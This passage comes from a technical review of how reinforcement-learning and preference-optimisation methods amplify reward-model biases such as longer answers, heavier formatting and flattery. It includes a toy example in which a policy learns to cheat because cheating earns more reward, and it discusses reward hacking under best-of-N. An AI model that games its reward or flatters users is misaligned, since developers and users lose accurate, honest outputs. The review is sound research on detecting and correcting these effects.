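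When the policy learns from a limited number of samples, chance can give one action an early lead. Geodesic started two equally good actions at the same probability and found that the policy ended up favouring different actions in different runs. The runs differed more with small batches and large updates. Two training runs from the same model with the same reward could therefore produce different behaviour.

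Training can also favor a lower-reward action for a while if the policy starts out choosing it more often. In another example, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time and cheating always earns the full reward. If the policy starts with 10% honest attempts and 1% cheating, with the rest failing, the first update to the honest action is almost eight times as large as the update to cheating. The policy learns to do the task honestly first, but with enough training it shifts to cheating because cheating earns a higher average reward.

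Geodesic stresses that this doesn't prove language models behave the same way. The model covers only one task and a handful of actions. In Zhao's experiments, two models with similar starting splits converged on different formats, so an initial lead did not determine the outcome.

The toy model also shows a limit of the random-reward control: a trait can stay flat under random rewards even if the algorithm would amplify it under an informative reward. In the toy model, the lead grows only because the reward favours the first two actions over the third. If all rewards were random, every action would have the same expected reward, the average update would be zero, and the effect would disappear. The effect of GRPO's length normalisation similarly depends on having a real reward.

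### Applying the control to a reward model

All the language-model experiments here used maths problems with checkable answers, and none trained a policy against a learned reward model. Habits such as flattery or long-windedness could grow in the same way during RLHF, but this is an inference. It may not hold because RLHF usually has a KL penalty, which would limit such drift, and Shao and colleagues used none.

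*Spurious Rewards* recommends uninformative rewards as a routine baseline, and its summary for general readers calls them "diagnostic controls". For RLHF, a developer could shuffle the reward model's scores among the responses to each prompt. This keeps the spread of scores but breaks their link to any trait of the responses. If agreement with users still rose on average over many shuffled runs, the reward model's preferences could not be the cause of that rise. But subtracting that rise from the rise in an ordinary run would not give the reward model's share, because its preferences can interact with the other causes.

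## Longer answers from the reward model, from GRPO and from DPO

Researchers have separated the sources of length bias better than those of any other trait that training can amplify. They have traced longer answers to reward models that favour length, to a division step in GRPO's loss, and to the way DPO extends a preference beyond the responses in its training data. All three make answers longer, but a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

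### Reward models that score length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the growth in answer length under PPO to the reward model. Researchers who first noticed the growth had mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. The study trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of long-form answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

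*A Long Way to Go* measures how much of the rise in reward came from length by sorting responses into 20-token bands and comparing the scores before and after PPO within each band. If PPO had improved the answers in other ways, answers of the same length should score higher after training. These within-band gains made up 53% of the total reward gain on Stack, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. But the share on WebGPT was still only 15% in a run with a KL coefficient three times as large, which kept the lengths closer together.

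They then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone:

reward = 1 − | length/L − 1 |

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Simulated annotators (language models prompted to choose between two responses) preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model almost exactly as often as they preferred the policy trained on the real reward model.

| Dataset | Win rate against SFT, learned reward model | Win rate against SFT, length-only reward |
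|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The simulated annotators may prefer longer text, but training for length must have changed something else as well. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while responses from the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out padding such as repetition, so the policy adds words by writing more descriptively. If so, descriptive writing spread without being rewarded itself, much as the keyword did in Hahm's experiments.

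The preference data favoured length only slightly. The longer response won 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. Yet among responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The correlation was strongest for WebGPT, even though its data favoured length the least, so much of the amplification happened while fitting the reward model, before PPO began. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and became confident mainly on those where the longer response won. In most of their confident errors, the reward models scored the longer response higher.

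Changes to PPO, such as a larger KL coefficient or rescaled rewards, reduced the growth in length but never brought answers back to the SFT level. Changing the reward model's training data could make them shorter than the SFT model's. On Stack, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. The simulated annotators preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The base policy and the algorithm had not changed, so the reversal must come from the reward model.

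Balancing worked much less well elsewhere. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy still lengthened its answers, to 82 tokens. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the preferred response only 52.6% of the time after balancing.

### Formatting preferences pass into policies

Fein's audit showed that recent reward models don't all favour length. Many do favour formatting, however, and in *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced such a preference from the data to the policy. They removed every response with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which a formatted response was preferred to the same response without the formatting. When list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists on matched pairs rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised its preference for bold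 from 57.5% to 88%.

Next, Zhang and colleagues had four of these reward models each rank five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then used DPO to train Llama on the best and worst. Bold text and lists became more common in all four cases, and the reward models with planted biases generally had larger effects. Even the reward model without planted biases made lists more common, though it was close to neutral about them on matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering the data isn't enough to remove a reward model's bias. Alternatively, Llama's better answers may already have contained more lists, in which case even a neutral reward model would have selected for them.

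Zhang and colleagues also compared algorithms, using the same reward model and the same number of responses for it to score. PPO and iterated DPO, which collected new responses in each of three rounds, both produced more formatting than a single round of DPO. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, iterated DPO used about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did after 60,000, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the difference. They attribute it to learning from fresh responses. However, iterated DPO also reset its reference model each round, and PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, while DPO used 0.1. Both methods could therefore move further from the base policy than single-round DPO, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of optimisation pressure.

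Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found similar effects with unaltered public reward models. They used each reward model to label responses from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, then trained both models with DPO. With labels from the reward model GRM, Gemma's answers to a standard set of questions grew from 1,323 to 1,538 characters. The average number of paragraph breaks rose from 7.8 to 8.6, and the number of bold markers from 14.8 to 21.2. Llama's answers, on another set of questions, grew from 1,968 to 2,193 characters, but only a single example shows that its formatting increased too.

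When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from GRM's scores before labelling, both models wrote shorter answers after DPO than before it. The responses to be labelled and the training settings were the same as in the run without the penalty, so the labels explain the difference between the two runs. It is less clear whether the labels explain all of the growth in answer length when no penalty is applied.

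### Two divisions in GRPO's loss

Answers also get longer in reasoning models whose reward depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, wrote steadily longer answers as training went on. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO itself may cause part of this increase, which many people had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

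For each prompt, GRPO samples G responses y₁ to y_G with rewards r₁ to r_G and maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min( Rᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(Rᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ )

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and Rᵢₜ is the ratio of the new to the old probability of its token t, which GRPO clips. (The loss is −J. Many versions also include a KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues leave out.)

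At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The derivative of Rᵢₜ is then the derivative of the token's log-probability, and adding these up over a response gives the derivative of the log-probability of the whole response. The gradient is therefore

(1/G) Σᵢ ( Aᵢ/|yᵢ| ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

Weighting each response by its reward minus the group's mean reward, rᵢ − mean(r), follows the true gradient of the average reward. GRPO divides this weight by the response's length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and each division introduces a bias.

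If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, GRPO penalises each token of a 100-token answer by 0.01, but each token of a 1,000-token answer by only 0.001. Among right answers, it favours short ones, because they get a larger boost per token than long ones.

These two effects can offset each other. Suppose a group contains a short and a long right answer, each with an advantage of +1, and a short and a long wrong answer, each with an advantage of −1. The weights on the two long answers are +0.001 and −0.001, which cancel, as do the weights on the two short ones. The division pushes right answers to be shorter and wrong ones to be longer, so its effect on average length depends on how length and correctness are related in the model's answers.

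Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every weight. If only 1 is right, it is about 0.24, so the weights are multiplied by about 4. Very hard and very easy questions therefore count for more than they would under the true gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, overstates the effect when it describes the advantages on such questions as systematically larger. When 1 of 16 answers is right, that answer has an advantage of 3.9, but the 15 wrong ones have only −0.26 each, so the average absolute advantage is about half that of the evenly split group.

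This second division could magnify a length bias in RLHF, though it isn't one in itself. Suppose a reward model scores 16 equally good answers within a few hundredths of a point of each other, and the differences depend on length. Dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences count as much as differences of several points on another prompt. Liu and colleagues tested only rewards of 0 and 1, so this is an inference.

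### What Dr. GRPO changed

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It uses rᵢ − mean(r) as the advantage and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of |yᵢ|.

The pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on maths problems with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods. When the reward began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five maths benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. A Llama model with extra pretraining on maths showed a similar difference in answer length.

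Answers also got somewhat longer under Dr. GRPO, so the bias explains only part of the lengthening. Longer reasoning may have helped the model find right answers. The comparison removes both divisions at once, so it doesn't measure their separate effects. But dividing by the standard deviation scales right and wrong answers to the same question equally, so only the division by length gives a direct reason to expect their lengths to diverge.

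Later work supports this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler, supervised method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained on right answers alone, as expected if long wrong answers are penalized too little. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones, and used Liu's correction to check whether the length bias had distorted the comparison. Performance trends stayed the same, so correcting the bias doesn't necessarily change conclusions about accuracy. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* still recommended Dr. GRPO for runs in which responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

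PPO can have the same problem in practice. Its objective doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. They suspect that developers carried this over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. One of the five is TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so their PPO runs probably had this bias too. The bias can't explain why the balanced reward model on Stack led to shorter answers, since that run used the same library, but it may have contributed to the growth in length in the other runs.

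### How DPO's implicit reward can grow with length

DPO samples no responses during training, yet it also makes answers longer. It fits the policy's implicit reward, β·log(π/π_base), to the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β·log[ π(y_w|x)/π_base(y_w|x) ] − β·log[ π(y_l|x)/π_base(y_l|x) ] )

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. If training made each token about 5% more likely on average, then at β = 0.1 a 100-token answer would have an implicit reward of 0.49 and a 200-token answer 0.98.

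Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 in the dialogue dataset and 38 against 35 in the summarisation dataset. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. On the dialogue dataset, most of this growth happened within the first tenth of an epoch. Smaller β, which allows stronger optimisation, gave longer answers.

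They also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but that length explained 30–46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. An auditor who tested only the dataset's responses would have missed this. Park and colleagues conclude that the policy exploits its implicit reward on responses unlike those it trained on, much as PPO exploits a reward model.

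Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, though. When answers are sampled from the policy itself, the average of log(π/π_base) is the KL divergence from the base policy, which is never negative and accumulates token by token. So longer answers will tend to have a higher implicit reward in any policy that has moved away from its base policy, even if it learned nothing about length in training. This argument doesn't apply to the dataset's responses, which come from other writers.

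In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that length explained more of the implicit reward in policies that stayed closer to the base policy, and more in a 1-billion-parameter model than in larger ones. The explanation above is therefore incomplete, because it predicts a stronger correlation as the policy moves further from its base. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to its base, relies on the simplest feature in the data. A larger β, which keeps the policy closer to its base, may therefore reduce the growth in length while making length a larger share of what the model learns.

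DPO's loss also depends only on the responses in the dataset, so very different policies can minimise it. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which the base policy gives A and B equally often and annotators prefer A to B half the time. A policy that splits evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each of them 1% of the time and gives C, which never appears in the data, 98% of the time. In a small simulation, DPO and two related algorithms moved probability to responses outside the data. Very long answers can gain probability in the same way if few pairs in the data contain them.

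Strong optimisation causes problems besides extra length. As Rafailov and colleagues let policies move further from the starting model, the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell. With the loosest constraints, win rates peaked after only a quarter of the data. Penalising length changed this pattern but didn't remove the decline.

### Changing DPO's loss or its labels

Park and colleagues' correction adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) inside σ, where α sets its strength. The length difference then accounts for part of each preference, so training pushes the policy less toward longer answers. The corrected policies' answers stayed close to the SFT model's in length, and at equal lengths they won up to 15–20% more often than ordinary DPO. The derivation starts by subtracting α|y| from the reward, so the correction amounts to a length penalty. Such a penalty could offset a length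 bias from any source, so its success doesn't show that DPO's loss caused the growth in length.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the stronger claim that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, and offers a proof. It modifies the loss to reduce the influence of extra length on a response's likelihood, which made outputs 10–40% shorter. This is better evidence that the loss contributes to longer answers, but the modification may also counteract a preference for length in the data.

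Another approach is to keep the loss fixed and vary the labels. Shinoda and colleagues didn't design their experiment for this, but they used three reward models, with and without length corrections. Their results can be sorted by how often the labels favoured the longer answer. Lengths are in characters, for answers to the AlpacaEval questions.

| Source of the labels | Longer answer chosen | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 |
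|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 1,507 | 1,968 |
| GRM, length penalty | 25.7% | 1,400 | 1,571 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 41.1% | 1,611 | 1,881 |
| FsfairX, regression correction | 41.7% | 1,522 | 1,929 |
| INF | 50.8% | 1,919 | 2,201 |
| GRM, regression correction | 52.7% | 1,659 | 2,119 |
| GRM | 54.9% | 1,779 | 2,193 |
| FsfairX | 63.2% | 1,931 | 2,368 |

The labels clearly affect length, but answers still grew when the labels marked longer and shorter answers as better about equally often. With INF's labels, Gemma's answers grew by 27% and Llama's by 12%. Gemma's answers grew by 7% even when the labels marked the shorter answer as better 59% of the time.

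DPO may have caused this extra growth, but two other explanations are possible. The percentages don't reflect how much longer the chosen answers were, so a few chosen answers that were much longer than the rejected ones could outweigh many that were slightly shorter. INF also tended to choose answers with more bold text and more paragraphs, and a model that learns to write structured overviews will usually write more. Training on pairs whose two answers are equally long would rule out the first explanation but not the second.

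### Observations that separate the three sources

The three sources predict different results in three comparisons:

| Comparison | Reward model favours length | GRPO divides by length | DPO extrapolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | Both get longer | Wrong answers get longer relative to right ones | Both get longer |
| Training with a reward or labels that are neutral about length | Growth stops | The gap between right and wrong answers still appears | Growth may continue |
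| Changing only the loss | Growth continues | The gap shrinks | Growth shrinks |

The first comparison must use answers to the same question. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are the harder ones, which tend to need longer answers, so the average wrong answer can get longer even if the algorithm is unbiased. In RLHF, where many prompts have no right answer, one can instead compare responses that score above and below their group's average.

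The second comparison needs a reward that is neutral about length, and the RLCD result shows that balancing the training data isn't enough to produce one. A neutral reward doesn't correlate with length on the policy's own responses, and this needs rechecking during training because those responses change. Random rewards are neutral, but they can't reveal GRPO's length bias, which appears only with an informative reward. A reward based on an automatic check of the answer works better, provided that longer answers aren't already more likely to be correct.

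Replacing GRPO with Dr. GRPO is the clearest case of changing only the loss, but dividing by a constant also alters the size of the updates, so one version may move further from the base policy in the same number of steps. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence, as well as at equal numbers of steps, would show whether the difference in length comes from the bias in GRPO's loss or from the amount of training. DPO has no equally clean replacement, because the modified losses tested so far also counteract any preference for length in the data.

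## Best-of-N compared with reinforcement learning, and the effect of sampling settings

Replacing one loss with another shows what the first contributed, but the replacement can have side effects. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it has no learning algorithm and only selects among the base policy's responses. It therefore involves no update clipping, length normalisation, or learning that carries over from one prompt to another. If a trait becomes more common under best-of-N, the base policy and the reward model are enough to explain the increase. If it becomes more common only under reinforcement learning with the same two models, the algorithm may be responsible, although the two methods may also differ in how hard they optimise.

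### A worked example

Suppose 20% of the base policy's responses to a prompt are flattering, and every flattering response scores higher than every plain one. Best-of-N then returns a plain response only if all N samples are plain, which happens with probability 0.8^N, so it returns a flattering one with probability 1 − 0.8^N. The table also shows this calculation for a base rate of 1%, and the largest possible KL divergence from the base policy.

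| N | Flattering share, base rate 20% | Flattering share, base rate 1% | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 59% | 4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 97% | 15% | 1.84 |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 47% | 3.17 |

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of reward scores, so it selects flattering responses equally often whether they outscore the others by a hundredth of a point or by ten points. In reinforcement learning with a fixed β, a larger gap leads to more flattery.

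Best-of-N can also multiply a trait's rate by at most N, because it can only return one of the N samples. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. A trait with a base rate of 0.1% can't exceed 1.6% under best-of-N at N = 16. With reinforcement learning, a one-point reward advantage and a β of 0.1 would raise the same trait to 96% at the KL-regularised optimum. Finding little change under best-of-N therefore doesn't rule out a reward-model bias towards something the base policy rarely does.

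The calculation applies to one prompt at a time. A policy with an average rate of 20% might flatter in every response to a fifth of its prompts and never on the rest, and best-of-N would then change nothing. Best-of-16 raised the rate of Hahm's keyword from 20% to only 60%, while PPO raised it to 100%, probably because the starting rate varied between prompts and best-of-16 didn't always select a response with the keyword when one was available.

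The KL bound in the last column comes from the ranking. Let u be the share of the base policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density N·u^(N−1), so the KL divergence is

∫ N·u^(N−1) · log( N·u^(N−1) ) du = log N − (N−1)/N

with the integral running from 0 to 1. (A nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural.) This is exact only if no two samples are ever the same or tied. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter ones. If the base policy has only two possible responses, each equally likely, no amount of selection can move it further than log 2, or 0.69 nats.

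### The gold-reward experiments of 2022

The classic comparison of the two methods is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised fine-tuned GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold model's scores.

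The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score improves early on, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gains. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data up to N = 1,000, and the same form then predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

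At equal KL, PPO improved the gold score less than best-of-N did, but it also did less damage through over-optimisation. PPO used far more KL to reach the same point. Best-of-N's KL grows with log N, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike. PPO at first had a lower gold score for the same proxy score, but eventually reached a higher peak.

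These experiments measure over-optimisation as a whole, not any particular bias. A falling gold score could reflect longer answers, more flattery or something else. The gold model's biases also count as quality, so if the gold model favoured long answers, a policy that learned to write them would seem to have improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

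### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal pressure

The KL-regularised optimum has the highest average reward of any policy at the same KL. PPO needed more KL than best-of-N to reach the same reward, so it must have been well short of that optimum, and much of its movement away from the base policy did not increase the reward. Gao and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero in these runs, so nothing discouraged such movement. When they added a penalty, PPO achieved a higher proxy score at a given KL, but the gold score at that KL stayed the same, so the penalty affected the gold score only in the way that stopping training earlier would.

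Movement that doesn't increase reward matters for attribution because it can change traits that don't affect the reward model's score. A policy that switched from British to American spelling in every answer would increase its KL without changing its reward. Conversely, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. In the worked example, making every response flattering takes only log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats. Best-of-16 can reach a KL of up to 1.84 nats and still leave 3% of responses plain, because some of that KL comes from choosing among the flattering responses. A training run that learned only to flatter would end up with more of the bias than best-of-16, at a lower KL.

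*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an extreme case. The reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. If X is heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can achieve any average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true value.

For example, suppose the probability that a base-policy response scores above t is 1/t², and the policy changes so that 1% of its responses score above 1,000. Responses that score above 1,000 average 2,000 under this distribution, so the policy's average reward rises by about 20 points. The base policy gave such responses one time in a million, but the KL is only about 0.08 nats because the policy is otherwise unchanged. If 0.01% of responses score above 100,000 instead, the rise in reward is the same and the KL is about 0.001. With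 light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, a small KL allows only a small rise in reward. If light-tailed errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, stronger optimisation keeps improving the responses.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the base policy was very unlikely to write the ones they found. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by a few hundredths of a point. They also doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and a bias towards length or flattery clearly isn't random noise. Their result is most useful here as a warning that a low KL doesn't guarantee that a policy has picked up little of a reward model's error.

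A developer comparing best-of-N with a trained policy could therefore plot how often the trait appears against the mean proxy score as well as against KL. If the trained policy produces more flattery than best-of-N at the same proxy score, the reward model's preference for flattery is probably not the only cause.

### What happens as N grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

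C/N + √(N·ε²)

C measures how poorly the base policy covers the good responses, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses. The first term shrinks as N grows because a good response is more likely to be among the samples. The second grows because selection can multiply any response's probability, and therefore the average squared error, by up to N. The two terms balance when N is around (C/ε)^(2/3), so reducing ε to an eighth of its value would make this N four times as large.

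Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss does grow with √N. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy under one open reward model rose with N and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K. However, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) finds that best-of-N does better in theory when judged by how often its responses win comparisons than when judged by their average true reward, though reward hacking remains possible.

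The √N growth can't continue for a common bias. If 20% of the base policy's responses are flattering, selection can make flattery at most five times as common, and in the worked example flattery nearly reaches that limit by N = 16. Large values of N mainly amplify flaws that affect rare, very high-scoring responses.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise. If Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at rank u, the average quality under best-of-N is

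∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Almost all the weight is on roughly the top 1/N of responses, so a flaw in the top 1% has little effect until N approaches 100. The same formula works for a trait if Q(u) is the share of responses at rank u that have it.

The formula also shows that average true reward can change direction more than once as N grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that it changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward. Gui and colleagues guarantee a single peak only when Q has a single peak. Suppose a trait appears in every response between the 50th and 90th percentiles of reward, in every response in the top 0.1%, and nowhere else. Its rate rises from 40% at N = 1 to 61% at N = 3, falls to 5% at N = 50, and rises again to 63% at N = 1,000. A test at a single value of N could therefore find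 the trait to be rare or common, depending on the value chosen.

The quality of the responses a reward model ranks highest depends on how its errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues show that, under the simplest assumptions, quality keeps improving with N if the errors are normally distributed, levels off if their tails are exponential, and eventually returns to the base policy's average if the tails are heavier. But even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than picking a response at random if they vary most on bad responses, because those responses then get most of the highest scores.

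In practice, such failures seem uncommon at moderate N. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average, and all six were on the same set of Python programming problems. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 points by N = 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, any selection reduced accuracy. The risk depended on which policy and reward model were paired.

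They also found that the format of the reward model's input can matter. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored maths answers together with the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and did not fall significantly afterwards. When it scored the answers alone, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower by N = 256. But when they masked the question and kept the usual chat format, accuracy again did not fall significantly, so the missing question alone can't explain the drop. An experimenter who compares best-of-N with PPO should therefore check that both format the reward model's input the same way.

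### Estimating the optimum without training

Replacing PPO with best-of-N removes the RL algorithm but also changes the target, because best-of-N isn't designed to approximate the KL-regularised optimum. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a variant that comes closer to this optimum by setting N to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward. Real scores are not spread evenly. Converting them to ranks makes them even, but Best-of-Poisson then approximates the optimum for ranks, whereas PPO normally trains on the scores themselves.

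A more direct method is to estimate the trait's rate at the optimum by drawing a large sample of base-policy responses, weighting each by exp(r/β), and taking the weighted share that has the trait. If a PPO-trained policy has a clearly higher rate than this estimate, the excess probably comes from training. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is so small that a few samples have almost all the weight.

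In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this weighting in an updated version of Gao's experiment. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of preference pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 and drew 8,192 responses to each test prompt. The largest improvement in gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, and the pattern was nearly the same for best-of-N and exponential weighting. In theory, the KL worth using grows only with log M, so a hundred times as much data raises it by just a few nats.

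If best-of-N and the KL-regularised optimum behave this similarly, the difference Gao and colleagues found between best-of-N and PPO probably came from PPO's training rather than from the optimum it targets. This evidence is only suggestive, because Aouad and colleagues used different models, compared peak scores rather than whole curves, and trained no policies.

### Sampling settings during training

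Sampling settings affect a bias by determining which responses the reward model scores during training and which responses users see afterward.

Temperature affects sampling the same way in best-of-N and reinforcement learning. At temperature T, a token's probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so a higher T makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose a flattering answer depends on one opening token, which the policy picks 1% of the time at T = 1. In a group of 16 rollouts, the chance that at least one is flattering is 2% at T = 0.7, 15% at T = 1 and 52% at T = 1.5. Training can't reinforce flattery that never appears in the rollouts, so the rollout temperature could determine how soon it starts to amplify this bias, if it ever does.

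There is little evidence on how rollout temperature affects the amplification of reward-model biases. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) compares GRPO at a fixed temperature with a method that learns when to raise or lower it, and the learned method produced responses about 30–40% longer. But the tasks were reasoning problems, where longer answers may be better, and the method adds a learned controller as well as changing the temperature. No published experiment seems to vary only the rollout temperature while training against a learned reward model and measuring a bias.

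Group size, the number of rollouts per prompt in GRPO, could also matter. If only one response in a group of G has a trait, and the trait alone earns the reward, dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of √(G−1), or 1.7 for a group of 4 and 3.9 for a group of 16. If half the responses have the trait, their advantage is 1 at either size. Larger groups should therefore strengthen rare rewarded traits relative to common ones if the total number of rollouts stays the same. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, should show much less of this effect.

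Most experiments on group size don't measure any such trait. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 but reports only test loss and efficiency. *GD²PO* (2026) compares groups of 4 and 8 on a task that rewards both helpfulness and safety. Groups of 8 led to better overall scores and revealed more conflicts between the two rewards, but the comparison doesn't measure a bias such as length or flattery.

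*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) does report response length. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gave noticeably shorter answers in a run with a group size of 2, but that run also had no KL penalty, so either change could be the cause. In a separate comparison, GRPO's answers became shorter and less complete as β fell, sometimes with no reasoning at all. The paper attributes this to GRPO averaging its loss within each response, which fits Liu's finding that dividing by length favours short answers among the correct ones.

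For methods that learn from preference pairs, the corresponding choice is which model generates the responses. On-policy pairs come from the current policy, and off-policy pairs come from an older version or another model. On-policy pairs expose the reward model to the policy's current habits, including any that training has just strengthened. But once both responses in most pairs have the same habit, the pairs largely stop reinforcing it, as in the last round of Hahm's iterated RLHF.

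*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compares on-policy and off-policy data for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On-policy pairs did better by 5.7 percentage points in maths and 7.0 in coding, but worse by about 3 points each in creative writing and personal recommendations. These are length-adjusted win rates, so they don't show whether a bias grew. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that models trained on on-policy pairs were more prone to verbosity, and attributes this to the reward model that selected the pairs, which favoured longer answers. The verbosity may therefore come from how the pairs were selected rather than from who wrote the responses. A clean test would use the same reward model to label both kinds of pairs, and would keep β and the reference model fixed. Zhang's comparison of iterated with single-round DPO did not keep the reference model fixed.

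### Sampling settings after training

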